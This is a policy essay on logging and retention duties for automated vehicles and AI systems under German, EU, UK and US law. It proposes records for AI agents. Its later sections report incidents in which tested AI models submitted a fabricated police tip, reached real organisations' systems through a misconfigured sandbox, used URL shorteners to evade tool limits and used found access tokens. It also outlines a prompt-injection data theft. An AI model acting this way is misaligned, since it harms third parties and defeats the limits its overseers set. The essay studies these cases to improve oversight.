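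### Who was in control

Liability best explains what the record contains when a car passes control between the driver and the system. German law presumes that a driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service. A Level 3 driver whose car never asked them to take over therefore needs a record that shows this, and Section 63a requires a record that covers little else.

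French law is more explicit. For the purpose of compensating victims, it allows the transfer of only the data strictly necessary to establish whether the system was driving or how the human took back control. SMMT, the British carmakers' association, cited this as an example of the legal certainty it wanted.

Criminal law would justify logging handovers of control even if nobody could sue for compensation. The Law Commissions pointed out that if a motorcyclist dies, a human driver could face many years in prison, whereas a company whose system was driving could face regulatory sanctions.

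The theory does not explain why the shuttle's log is much longer than a Level 3 car's. The shuttle has no driver to blame, so its log should be shorter. Of the 17 occurrences the EU requires it to record, only four concern control: activation, deactivation, and the messages to and from the remote operator. At most three of Germany's 13 categories concern control, and the rest include network bandwidth and the status of the lights.

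Neither the German nor the EU list covers what the software detected and planned. Both should if, as a defender of the theory might argue, the lists have changed because people dispute how well a driverless vehicle drove, not who was driving it. Some respondents to the Law Commissions wanted much more recorded. The IUA, an insurers' association, asked for camera footage and the vehicle's speed before impact. Reed Mobility asked for the objects the vehicle had detected, how it classified them, how it expected them to move and how that changed its planned path.

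Lawmakers may require more data where the injured person has more to prove, but the pattern is not consistent. Under Germany's strict liability, the cyclist has little to prove. In California the cyclist must show carelessness or a defect, and the state requires richer sensor data. Arizona places a broadly similar burden of proof on an injured person but requires no recorder for the driving system. Recording duties can also be the same where liability differs. The UN rules on automated lane keeping prescribe the same log for Germany, where the holder is liable, and for Britain, where the insurer is.

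### Records for supervising fleets

Much of this data makes more sense as a tool for regulators. Before a company deploys driverless cars in California, it must normally have driven 50,000 test miles in autonomous mode. It must also give the DMV its reports of collisions, hard braking and stuck vehicles from the previous 12 months. Most of these events injure nobody. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes may never lead to a claim, but a company whose cars do this every day may not be ready for a permit. Germany's data on bandwidth probably serves a similar purpose, since an authority must decide whether an area is suitable for vehicles that depend on a radio link.

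The most detailed lists of what vehicles must record come from vehicle approval rules, which do not decide who pays. The European Commission's regulation requires manufacturers to give the approval authorities data from vehicles in service, but it leaves access to the log to other laws. It also lets member states regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic. An injured person benefits from these rules only if another law gives them access to the log.

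Liability explains even less of the duty to fit an ordinary crash recorder. The Law Commissions say the recorder's purpose under European and UN rules is to help authorities find patterns across many crashes, which is why the data are anonymous. They did not think it could be used to determine liability, so they concentrated on the driving system's own log, the DSSAD. Lawyers may still use crash-recorder data when they can get them, as they did after the Key Largo crash.

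Companies have their own reasons to want records. Mobileye, which develops driving automation, supported compulsory recording of when and where the automation is activated. It argued that the main purpose of investigating a mishap is to correct the cause and prevent a recurrence, not to find a human culprit.

### How long the record lasts

The 39-month retention period proposed in Britain is explicitly based on the time limit for suing. Germany's section 63a appears to reflect the same concern. Data from ordinary driving are kept for six months and data from an accident for three years, a difference that is hard to explain if nobody expected a claim. California's three-year period is also longer than the usual time limit for suing there.

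Respondents to the Law Commissions disagreed about how closely the retention period should follow the time limit for claims. Of the 73 who answered the question about retention, 36 supported three years, and others suggested periods from six months to 21 years. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers, suggested the longest period, which would protect people injured as small children. Scotland's senior judges thought such late claims too rare to justify keeping vast quantities of data.

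The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, doubted that any retention period measured in years would be compatible with the right to privacy. The commissions chose 39 months. Mondaq's *The Law Commissions Joint Report Automated Vehicles* quotes their view that this period would not be "unduly onerous", because the log contains limited data.

SMMT called a three-year retention period disproportionate and said it knew of no other jurisdiction that required one. It overlooked California's 2012 statute, and it cited Germany's section 63a for the six-month period without mentioning the three years that apply after an accident. Its objection is stronger against keeping every entry from every uneventful trip for three years, which neither California nor Germany requires.

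SMMT also suggested changing the time limit for injury claims to suit the recorders. But the consultancy KPMG pointed out that the limit would have to change for all road accidents, because a victim can't be expected to know whether the car that hit them was able to drive itself. Saving a few megabytes per vehicle would not justify giving everyone hurt on the road less time to sue.

The rules in force for driverless vehicles in Germany and the EU, section 1g and the EU regulation, set no minimum period for keeping the log. The regulation does require approval authorities and manufacturers to keep documents about the system's design for at least ten years after production ends. An engineer could therefore study how the makers meant the shuttle to behave long after the record of what it did to the cyclist was gone.

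### When the record makes the rule work

Records can also influence liability. In Britain, an injured person in the driving seat can usually claim under the 2018 Act only if the car was driving itself. If the car hit a tree with nobody else around, that person would be the only witness and would have a motive to say that the system was on. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, a motor research centre, told the Law Commissions that without data on who was in control, the Act would be "unworkable in practice".

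Liability claims do not always require detailed decision records. A shuttle with no driving seat was obviously driving itself, so the cyclist's insurance claim could succeed without an activation log. Germany has made vehicle holders pay since 1909, long before cars had recorders. Legal scholar Wagner (2023), cited by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, notes that victims there can claim directly from the insurer and receive compensation quickly, without a long technical dispute. Casey argues that courts can find fault without finding the faulty line of code, which also suggests that modest records can be enough for liability.

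Records matter more when the insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer. Suppose it has paid the cyclist €15,000. If the log lists detected objects in a readable format, an expert might need only an afternoon to find the delay before braking. If the insurer has to sue for the data and spend €30,000 on specialists to interpret them, it will probably drop the claim. The manufacturer would be equally liable in both cases, but in the second it would pay nothing, and holders would cover the cost of its faulty software through their premiums.

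Wern and Lenzen (2025) report that insurers' claims against manufacturers often fail because the systems are complex and access to their data is limited. Stöber, Möller and Willmer (2024) nevertheless expect the cost of accidents to shift from holders and insurers to manufacturers. That shift seems unlikely unless insurers get better data. Neither view can be based on much experience. In April 2026 the KBA told the research service that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit and that it had approved only two Level 3 systems.

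The Scottish Law Commission's analysis reports manufacturers' worry that insurers would request more data than they needed to settle with victims and use it to bring product liability claims. In that light, the French rule looks favourable to manufacturers, because data limited to who was in control can show an insurer that it has to pay, but not whether it has a good case against the manufacturer. Liability therefore affects what data others can see, partly because companies that could be held liable lobby to keep disclosure narrow.

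Stellantis, Renault and SMMT also wanted companies to share data only with the consent of the vehicle's owner or registered keeper. The Law Commissions feared that owners would refuse if the data showed they had been driving and were at fault. The Department for Transport expects insurers to rely on agreements with their customers and the companies that control the data if the government imposes no duty to share it. A customer might agree to sharing as a condition of the policy, but the company that holds the log would also have to agree, and the insurer may want to sue that company.

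## What AI law already makes general AI systems record

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing to keep automatic logs, whether or not anyone is likely to sue. This duty does not cover the shuttle or most AI agents. Like the vehicle approval rules, the Act leaves the question of who pays for harm to other laws. In the United States, California requires developers of the most powerful models to report disasters, and New York will soon do the same. California also bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense.

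### What the log must make possible

The logging duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which are classified mainly by their purpose. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people spot when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or when someone has modified it substantially. It must also help whoever develops the system or puts it on the market (the provider) monitor it after sale, and help whoever uses it professionally (the deployer) monitor its operation.

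For most systems, Article 12 gives no further detail and does not even mention timestamps or software versions. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, by contrast, list 17 occurrences and the data to store with each. Suppose an employer's screening tool sorts 400 job applications and rejects a woman because it read two years of parental leave as unemployment. An expert could find the mistake if the tool logged the facts it extracted from each application and the score it gave, but nobody could if it logged only its start and finish times and the number of files it processed. This sparser log probably breaks Article 12, since it would not help anyone spot discrimination, but the provider could argue otherwise because the text does not mention scores.

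Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. The log must include at least when each use started and ended, the database the system searched, any input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. If police stopped the wrong man, his lawyer could find out which image led to the match and who confirmed it. The list does not include how close the match was or any inputs that produced no match. Omitting those inputs protects passers-by but makes it hard to check how often the system misses someone.

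*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share the work, even a full log of inputs, outputs and software tools is not enough, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. If a recruiter approved all 400 results in three minutes, that might explain the woman's rejection better than her score does. The shuttle's log has the same gap for the control-room employee. This is a weak reading of Article 12, though, because the article requires the names of the people who check results only for biometric identification, which suggests that other logs can omit them.

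### Six months

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs the company controls, so an employer whose screening tool runs on the provider's servers may have no logs to keep. Other EU or national laws, especially data-protection law, can change the period.

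The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not increase when someone complains, unlike the six-month period in Germany's section 63a, which increases after an accident. In France, a rejected job applicant has five years from discovering discrimination to sue, so a hiring tool's log could be deleted four and a half years before the deadline. A court might decide that the tool's purpose calls for keeping logs longer, but a company setting its storage period cannot be sure of that. The Act requires providers to keep design documents for ten years.

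### Reports of serious incidents

Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or for an infringement that harms people in several countries.

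A screening tool that consistently marked down women could therefore trigger a report even if nobody was physically hurt. The law firm Latham & Watkins concludes from the European Commission's draft guidance that the Commission wants the reporting duty to be broad. But the deadline starts when a company becomes aware of the incident, and a provider that never analyses its logs may not notice a pattern of discrimination. The report goes to the authorities, so the applicant might never see it.

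After reporting, the provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This safeguard is useful, but read literally it restricts only investigations, so a routine update could still replace the version that caused the harm. It also does not require anyone to preserve the logs.

### Why the shuttle falls outside

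The shuttle's driving software is a safety component of a vehicle that needs official approval, so it probably counts as high-risk. But the Act exempts products covered by certain EU safety laws, including those on vehicle type approval, from almost all its duties. The current text of this exemption, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not list Articles 12, 19, 26 or 73 among those that still apply. EU lawmakers chose to add AI requirements to each sector's own rules instead.

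That choice could still affect the shuttle's recorder. The Act amends the vehicle safety regulation under which the Commission made its 2022 rules for driverless vehicles. When the Commission next adopts such rules for AI safety components, it must take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12. This duty took effect on 27 July 2026, too late for the Commission's March amendments. It does not cover Articles 19 and 26, so the Commission could expand the list of 17 occurrences without setting a retention period.

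The Act does cover some software used with the shuttle. If the operating company used AI to rate how quickly the control-room employee answered the shuttle's requests, that system would be high-risk because it evaluates a worker's performance. The Act would then require a log from the rating system, although it does not require one from the shuttle's driving software.

The 2026 amendments extended the sector-by-sector approach to machinery, such as warehouse robots. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission must write the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery rules by August 2028.

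### An agent that hires and an agent that books

The EU AI Act classifies an AI agent as high-risk based on its purpose, regardless of its autonomy. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. Systems that pose no significant risk are excepted, such as a tool that only converts CVs to a standard format. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so an agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk.

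Suppose a customer asks an AI travel agent for the cheapest flight to Birmingham, meaning the English city, and it buys a non-refundable £900 ticket to Birmingham, Alabama. The company says the instruction was ambiguous, but the customer says the agent had access to a wedding invitation with the full address. A record of the instruction, the files the agent opened and the search it ran could settle the dispute, but the AI Act does not require one.

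| | Agent that screens applicants | Agent that books travel |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Normally yes | Normally no |
| Automatic log | Required, with little fixed content | Not required |
| Retention period | At least six months | None |
| Report of a serious incident | Required, including for discrimination | Not required |
| Notice that AI is involved | The employer must tell applicants | The provider must make it clear to people who deal with the agent |

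This division makes sense for protecting people's rights, because losing a job opportunity to a biased system is usually worse than losing £900. It is less convincing for deciding where evidence is needed. A booking agent may take 40 steps across a dozen websites and show the customer only the ticket, whereas a simple ranking tool does one thing to each application.

A general AI system can also become high-risk when someone uses it for a new purpose. If an employer uses a general office agent to rank job applicants, it has probably changed the agent's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer must then ensure that the agent can produce the required log, even though another company built it. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer must supply documentation, explain known failures and give targeted technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody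 may turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a clause in the terms of use could leave the employer without the technical means to meet its logging duty.

There is little official guidance on agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives the preliminary view that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them. In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the rules cover agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). This gives log designers little help, because the rules on general-purpose AI concern the underlying model and do not require a record of each task an agent performs.

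The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers. The 2026 amendments generally put it in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many leading agents. The Office can order a company to explain its system and to keep all the data needed to check compliance with the Act, and can fine it for disobeying. Such an order could stop the company from overwriting a log, but only if the Office issues it in time. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so the customer with the ticket to Alabama shouldn't count on receiving any of it.

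### Late rules and unfinished standards

The logging duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed it. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products that the Act covers directly, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

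The omnibus did not postpone Article 73's duty to report serious incidents. But the duty has little effect until the provisions that define a high-risk system start to apply.

A hiring agent on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. According to Cuatrecasas, a provider can even sell new units of the same agent without complying. Developers often replace the AI model inside an agent, and the omnibus does not settle whether a replacement is a significant change. It should count as one, since a new model may rank the same applicants differently. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

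Standards will matter more here than for vehicles because Article 12 leaves so much unspecified. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from one of the EU's standards bodies, went out for consultation in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. Companies will not have to follow it, but if the EU officially cites the final version, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers.

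The draft defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. This definition would be useful for an agent that should have asked for approval before paying and didn't, or for a shuttle that should have slowed down and didn't. The draft also bases how long logs are kept on the type of harm. If the harm is irreversible, the company must keep the logs until the harm and its cause can be identified. This is a better rule than a six-month period for everyone, although a company may not know about a harm when it deletes the log.

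The draft is less helpful on explanation. It describes traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for an authority or the provider to check that it matched the approved version and stayed within its intended purpose. A screening tool could pass that test and still have misread one woman's parental leave. (The Act's separate right to an explanation does not depend on the log.)

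The European draft relies on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Adam Leon Smith (2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft but neither standard was finished. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the usual formal vote if the consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation then wait for the next edition, so companies might start with a logging standard that has known faults. The quality management standard is further ahead and has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

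### Disaster reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" developers, which train the most powerful general AI models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

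These records do not log individual decisions. Under SB 53, a critical incident might be a loss of control over a model that results in injury, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A biased rejection or a wrong ticket falls far below that threshold.

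The contents differ too. SB 53 requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description in plain language. The developer writes this after the incident, as Waymo did with its account of the Miami Beach crash, whereas a log has to be recorded before anyone knows that something has gone wrong. A developer with 72 hours to report will need some internal monitoring, but it can decide what to monitor and how long to keep the results. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so an injured person could not obtain one through a public records request.

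### Blaming the AI

California's AB 316 is a liability rule and does not require any records. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts dates the rule from 1 January 2026 and calls it "narrow but targeted".

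California's AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, is narrow because the claimant must still prove every element of the case, such as carelessness and causation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the defence had succeeded. It cites a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about $812.

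The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) expressly allows evidence about causation, about whether the harm was foreseeable and about other people's share of the fault. The early text did not address this, so two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, reasonably feared that it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the point.

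That gives companies a reason to keep records. Suppose an attacker hides instructions on a hotel's website, and a booking agent that reads the page sends the attacker a customer's passport details. If the customer sues, the agent's developer cannot blame the agent's autonomy, but it can argue that the attacker was mostly at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the trick. To make either argument convincing, the developer would need a copy of the page as the agent read it, because the attacker may have removed the instructions since.

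The customer would need the same copy of the page to show that the trick was obvious and that the developer was careless not to block it. AB 316 does not require the developer to save the page, and unlike the EU's product liability rules, it creates no presumption against a company that fails to produce evidence. A customer whose agent works out of sight also can't take a screenshot, as Moffatt did of the chatbot's answer.

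## Which recording duties could carry over to AI agents

On the night of 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder while its developer, Anthropic, was testing it on live websites. Anthropic took ten weeks to notice, and could find the tip only because it had kept transcripts of its tests. The EU's logging duty did not yet apply, and California's SB 53 does not require logs of individual actions. Several recording duties for vehicles would have preserved useful evidence of what the model did, but a recorder that saves data only after a crash would have preserved nothing, because there was no crash to trigger it.

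### Eighty-one days

In the test, Claude had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending "anything destructive". They did not forbid submitting forms. At 11:27 p.m. local time, Claude submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website for public tips, and claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report. Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

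A filter marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. The company then shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was sent, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, although it was closer to three months.

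The first 72 days of delay came from a failure to find a transcript that already existed. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been reviewing old transcripts since July, but started with cybersecurity tests and reached lower-risk ones last. The other nine days went to finishing its technical review before telling the police. A short first notice would not have required a finished review. Companies in the United States have five days to report a serious automated-vehicle crash, and a similar deadline for telling the owner of an affected website seems reasonable.

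Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The tip did have minimal impact, but mostly because of a spam filter in Philadelphia. Without the filter, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

### From vehicle events to agent events

Most of the information that vehicle rules require to be recorded has a counterpart in an AI agent. The main unit of an agent's record is the tool call, a request from the model to other software, for example to open a web page or submit a form.

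| Vehicle | Agent | What the entry should contain |
|---|---|---|
| System switched on or off | Task started or stopped | Who started it, and with what instructions |
| Control passes between driver and system | Handover to or from a person | Who took over, and what was unfinished |
| Request to a remote operator, and the answer | Permission requested, granted or refused | The proposed action, what the person saw and the reply |
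| Steering or braking command | Tool call | The tool, the account used, the content sent and the result |
| Command from outside | Outside instruction received | The full text and its source |
| Departure from design conditions | Contact with something outside the permitted area | The address or account reached |
| System failure | Error, refused access or blocked action | The cause, and what the agent did next |
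| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Safe stop | Which steps were complete and which were not |
| Software version | Versions of the model, prompt and tools | Also memory and settings |

The entry for departures from design conditions would have helped Anthropic in four more serious cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the simulation connected. An alert when Claude first contacted a public internet address could have exposed the mistake within seconds.

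An AI agent's records should link each failure to what the agent did next. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. In one case, Claude used web-address shorteners to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages. The refused request and the successful one may each look harmless alone, but an investigator who sees them together can recognise the workaround.

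A safe stop is harder to define for an agent than for a shuttle, which can usually pull over. If an agent stops after cancelling a customer's old insurance policy but before buying the new one, it leaves the customer uninsured. The log should therefore list unfinished steps so that a person can finish or reverse them.

### The tip as a log

The log below is a reconstruction from published accounts by Anthropic and the police. It is not a copy of Anthropic's transcript.

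| No. | Event | Reconstructed entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task started | Automated test; Claude Haiku 4.5; versions of prompt and tools | Model reported, other versions unknown |
| 2 | Instructions received | Invent and perform example tasks on random pages; five prohibitions, none covering forms in general | Reported |
| 3 | Tool call | Open a case page on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com | Inferred |
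| 4 | Outside content received | Page about a murder, with a street name and a tip form but no description of a suspect | Reported |
| 5 | Permission | None requested | Inferred |
| 6 | Tool call | 18 July, 11:27 p.m.: submit the form, claiming a sighting near the named street; name and contact fields empty | Reported |
| 7 | Tool result | The website's response | Unknown |
| 8 | Task stopped | Time and reason | Unknown |

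None of these entries records a failure. The form went through, and Claude could have treated the tip as outside all five prohibitions. Only a comparison of entries 4 and 6 reveals that the model claimed to have spotted a person matching a description that the page did not contain. A list of occurrence flags like the EU's for vehicles would show that the agent had submitted a form to the police, but not that the contents were false. An agent's log therefore has to include content, which makes it far more sensitive than a vehicle's.

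The time of each entry also needs care, because many computer systems log in Coordinated Universal Time. Entry 6 would then read 03:27 on 19 July, and an investigator who searched the police records for a tip at that time and date would not find it.

Anthropic believes Claude was probably producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. To check that, an outsider would want to see any reasoning the model wrote between entries 4 and 6, although such reasoning may not be fully trustworthy.

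### Duties that carry over

Records of who was in control carry over well, but an agent can share control with people in more ways than a car can. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what investigators need after an attack on an agent. It distinguishes the autonomy that designers intended from the autonomy the agent had at each step. In one of its examples, an agent writes code that makes private data public, and a person presses "approve". To judge that person fairly, an investigator would need to know what was on the screen. The shuttle's log lacks the same information for the control-room employee. This information is easier to record for an agent, because a request for approval is often a few lines of text rather than live video.

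The log should also show handovers that fail to happen. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Claude submitted several by mistake because it expected another confirmation page, according to Anthropic's explanation, which Novaknown quotes. If the log contained both the planned stop and the submission, a simple program could flag the difference.

The duty to record software versions could carry over too, though an AI agent has more versions to track. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues trace this to a change in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A log with only the model's version would not have shown the cause. To rerun an incident, investigators may also need settings such as the random seed, which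 controls the randomness in the model's output. Pustozerova and colleagues also want the agent's memory recorded, with a full copy of any memory that the agent itself can change.

AI agents need a stricter rule for recording outside input than Germany's rule for automated vehicles, which requires the full content of commands but only metadata for other information sent to the vehicle. That distinction works for a shuttle because a command looks different from a weather report, but a language model receives both as text. An attacker can hide an instruction in an ordinary web page or email, and a log that stored only metadata for these would not record the instruction. The agent's operator therefore has to save the full text the agent read.

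Protection against tampering matters even more for agents, because an agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, a paper from May 2026, found that most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones. Another method puts a digital fingerprint of each entry into the next one. If someone altered entry 6 of the reconstructed log, its fingerprint would no longer match the one in entry 7. Someone who controlled the whole log could still recalculate every fingerprint, so a company should regularly send the latest one to an outsider.

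Fingerprints are useful only if records were being kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking dangerous requests and also switched off logging. The setting affected platforms where contractors were giving feedback on models. Turning off logging should create an entry naming whoever did it, and a setting that disables a safety filter should never disable the log too.

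### Storage without a crash

A vehicle recorder can discard most of its data because a crash shows which seconds to keep. California, for example, requires sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. The false tip involved no impact and no known error message, so nothing would have triggered a recorder to save the data leading up to it.

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and each takes 4 kilobytes to record, for a total of 8 megabytes a day. The table applies several retention periods to this agent and shows whether each would have preserved the records of two of Anthropic's incidents if the company had deleted them as soon as the period ended. The second, one of the four cybersecurity incidents, happened in January 2026, and Anthropic identified it in August.

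| Retention period | Tool calls kept | Storage | False tip, found after 72 days | January incident, found in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Fewer than one on average | About 3 kilobytes | Lost | Lost |
| 30 days | 60,000 | 240 megabytes | Lost | Lost |
| Six months | About 365,000 | About 1.5 gigabytes | Kept | Lost |
| Three years | About 2.2 million | About 8.8 gigabytes | Kept | Kept |

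In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may run out before anyone notices an attack that builds up gradually, for example through false entries planted in an agent's memory. California's three-year period for crash data, if applied to AI agents, would give most injured people time to discover the harm and bring a claim.

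Four kilobytes is enough for a command and a short reply. If the agent works by looking at a screen and the log includes a 300-kilobyte image for each call, three years of logs would take up about 660 gigabytes. A sensible compromise is to keep the text for three years and most images for a few weeks.

Triggers are still useful for extending the retention period. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases, even if nobody has reported an incident. But a list of risky actions covers only those its writers anticipated. The rules for the Philadelphia test, for example, prohibited purchases but did not cover forms. It is safer to keep a record of every tool call for the basic period and use triggers only to keep some records longer.

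Keeping records for a long time also achieves little unless someone reviews them. Anthropic first used AI agents to search for transcripts of cybersecurity tests and scanned about 141,000, but missed a set that included the January incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Nineteen days later, Anthropic found the false tip, a milder case.

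Better-organised entries would make such searches easier. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an investigator can easily understand "clicked the approve button" but learns little from a record of a click on one region of a web page. If form submissions had been logged as a separate type of entry, with the destination address, Anthropic could have used one query to list all the forms its models had sent to police websites.

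### Who should keep the record

Anthropic developed the model, ran the agent and set its task, so only one company had to search its files. Usually the evidence is spread across more parties. If a small travel company builds a booking agent on another company's model, the model's developer may have the model's input and output text. The travel company has the prompt and the software that turns the model's output into tool calls. The airline has the booking, and the customer knows which email account and files they let the agent use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that a deployer may not be able to monitor all the context that users provide.

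The travel company should keep the main record, because every instruction, tool call and result passes through its software. This resembles Germany's rule for vehicle holders and has the same weakness, because the company most likely to face a claim would control the evidence. German law also requires the manufacturer to enable the holder to store the data. The model's developer should likewise have to give the travel company exact version numbers and a record of changes.

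The airline's booking record would be a check that the travel company can't alter. In Tempe, data from Volvo's electronics confirmed Uber's figures for the car's motion. In Philadelphia, the police found the submission in their tip records after Anthropic told them about it, but nobody outside Anthropic had a comparable check on the rest of its account. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification, according to Bot Mutiny.

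A private person who runs an agent on a laptop shouldn't have to archive three years of activity in case a stranger makes a claim. The supplier could turn on a local log by default and let the user delete it. The services the agent contacts would still have their own records.

Responsibility is harder to trace when one agent instructs another. Suppose an office manager's agent asks an accounting firm's agent to delete 12 duplicate invoices, and 120 disappear. If both logs show a request for 12, the accounting firm's agent made the mistake. If both show 120, the office manager's agent did. If the first log shows 12 sent and the second shows 120 received, the message changed in transit or one of the logs is wrong. With only one log, the two companies might be unable to settle who was at fault.

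This comparison works only if both agents attach the same task number to their entries and number their messages. Timestamps are not enough, because the two companies' clocks may not match. Each log also needs to show whose authority the agent used. Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of the identity behind every tool call, since an agent may act with a user's permissions or with its own. If the agent logs in as the office manager, the manager will appear in the accounting firm's records as the person who deleted the files.

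The origin of that authority matters too. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens, which act like passwords, in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. An entry that recorded only a valid token would make this access look authorised.

### Identifiers and registers

*Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper, proposed three measures for tracking agents: activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers that show whether an agent is involved in an interaction and which one. An identifier would work somewhat like a number plate. The tip submitted through the police form had no name or contact details, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. If it had carried a label saying that it came from an automated Anthropic test, the website could have rejected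 it at once, or an officer could have contacted Anthropic that week.

A number plate is useful only with a register that links it to someone responsible. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes a register for companies that use agents. An administrator could look up an agent's name, identifier, owner and permissions, along with its completed tasks and how long each took. The purpose is partly commercial, because a company that rents out agents needs those records for its invoices. That could help, since companies tend to look after the records they bill from. But investigators also need to know how an agent completed a task, which a company doesn't need to record for an invoice.

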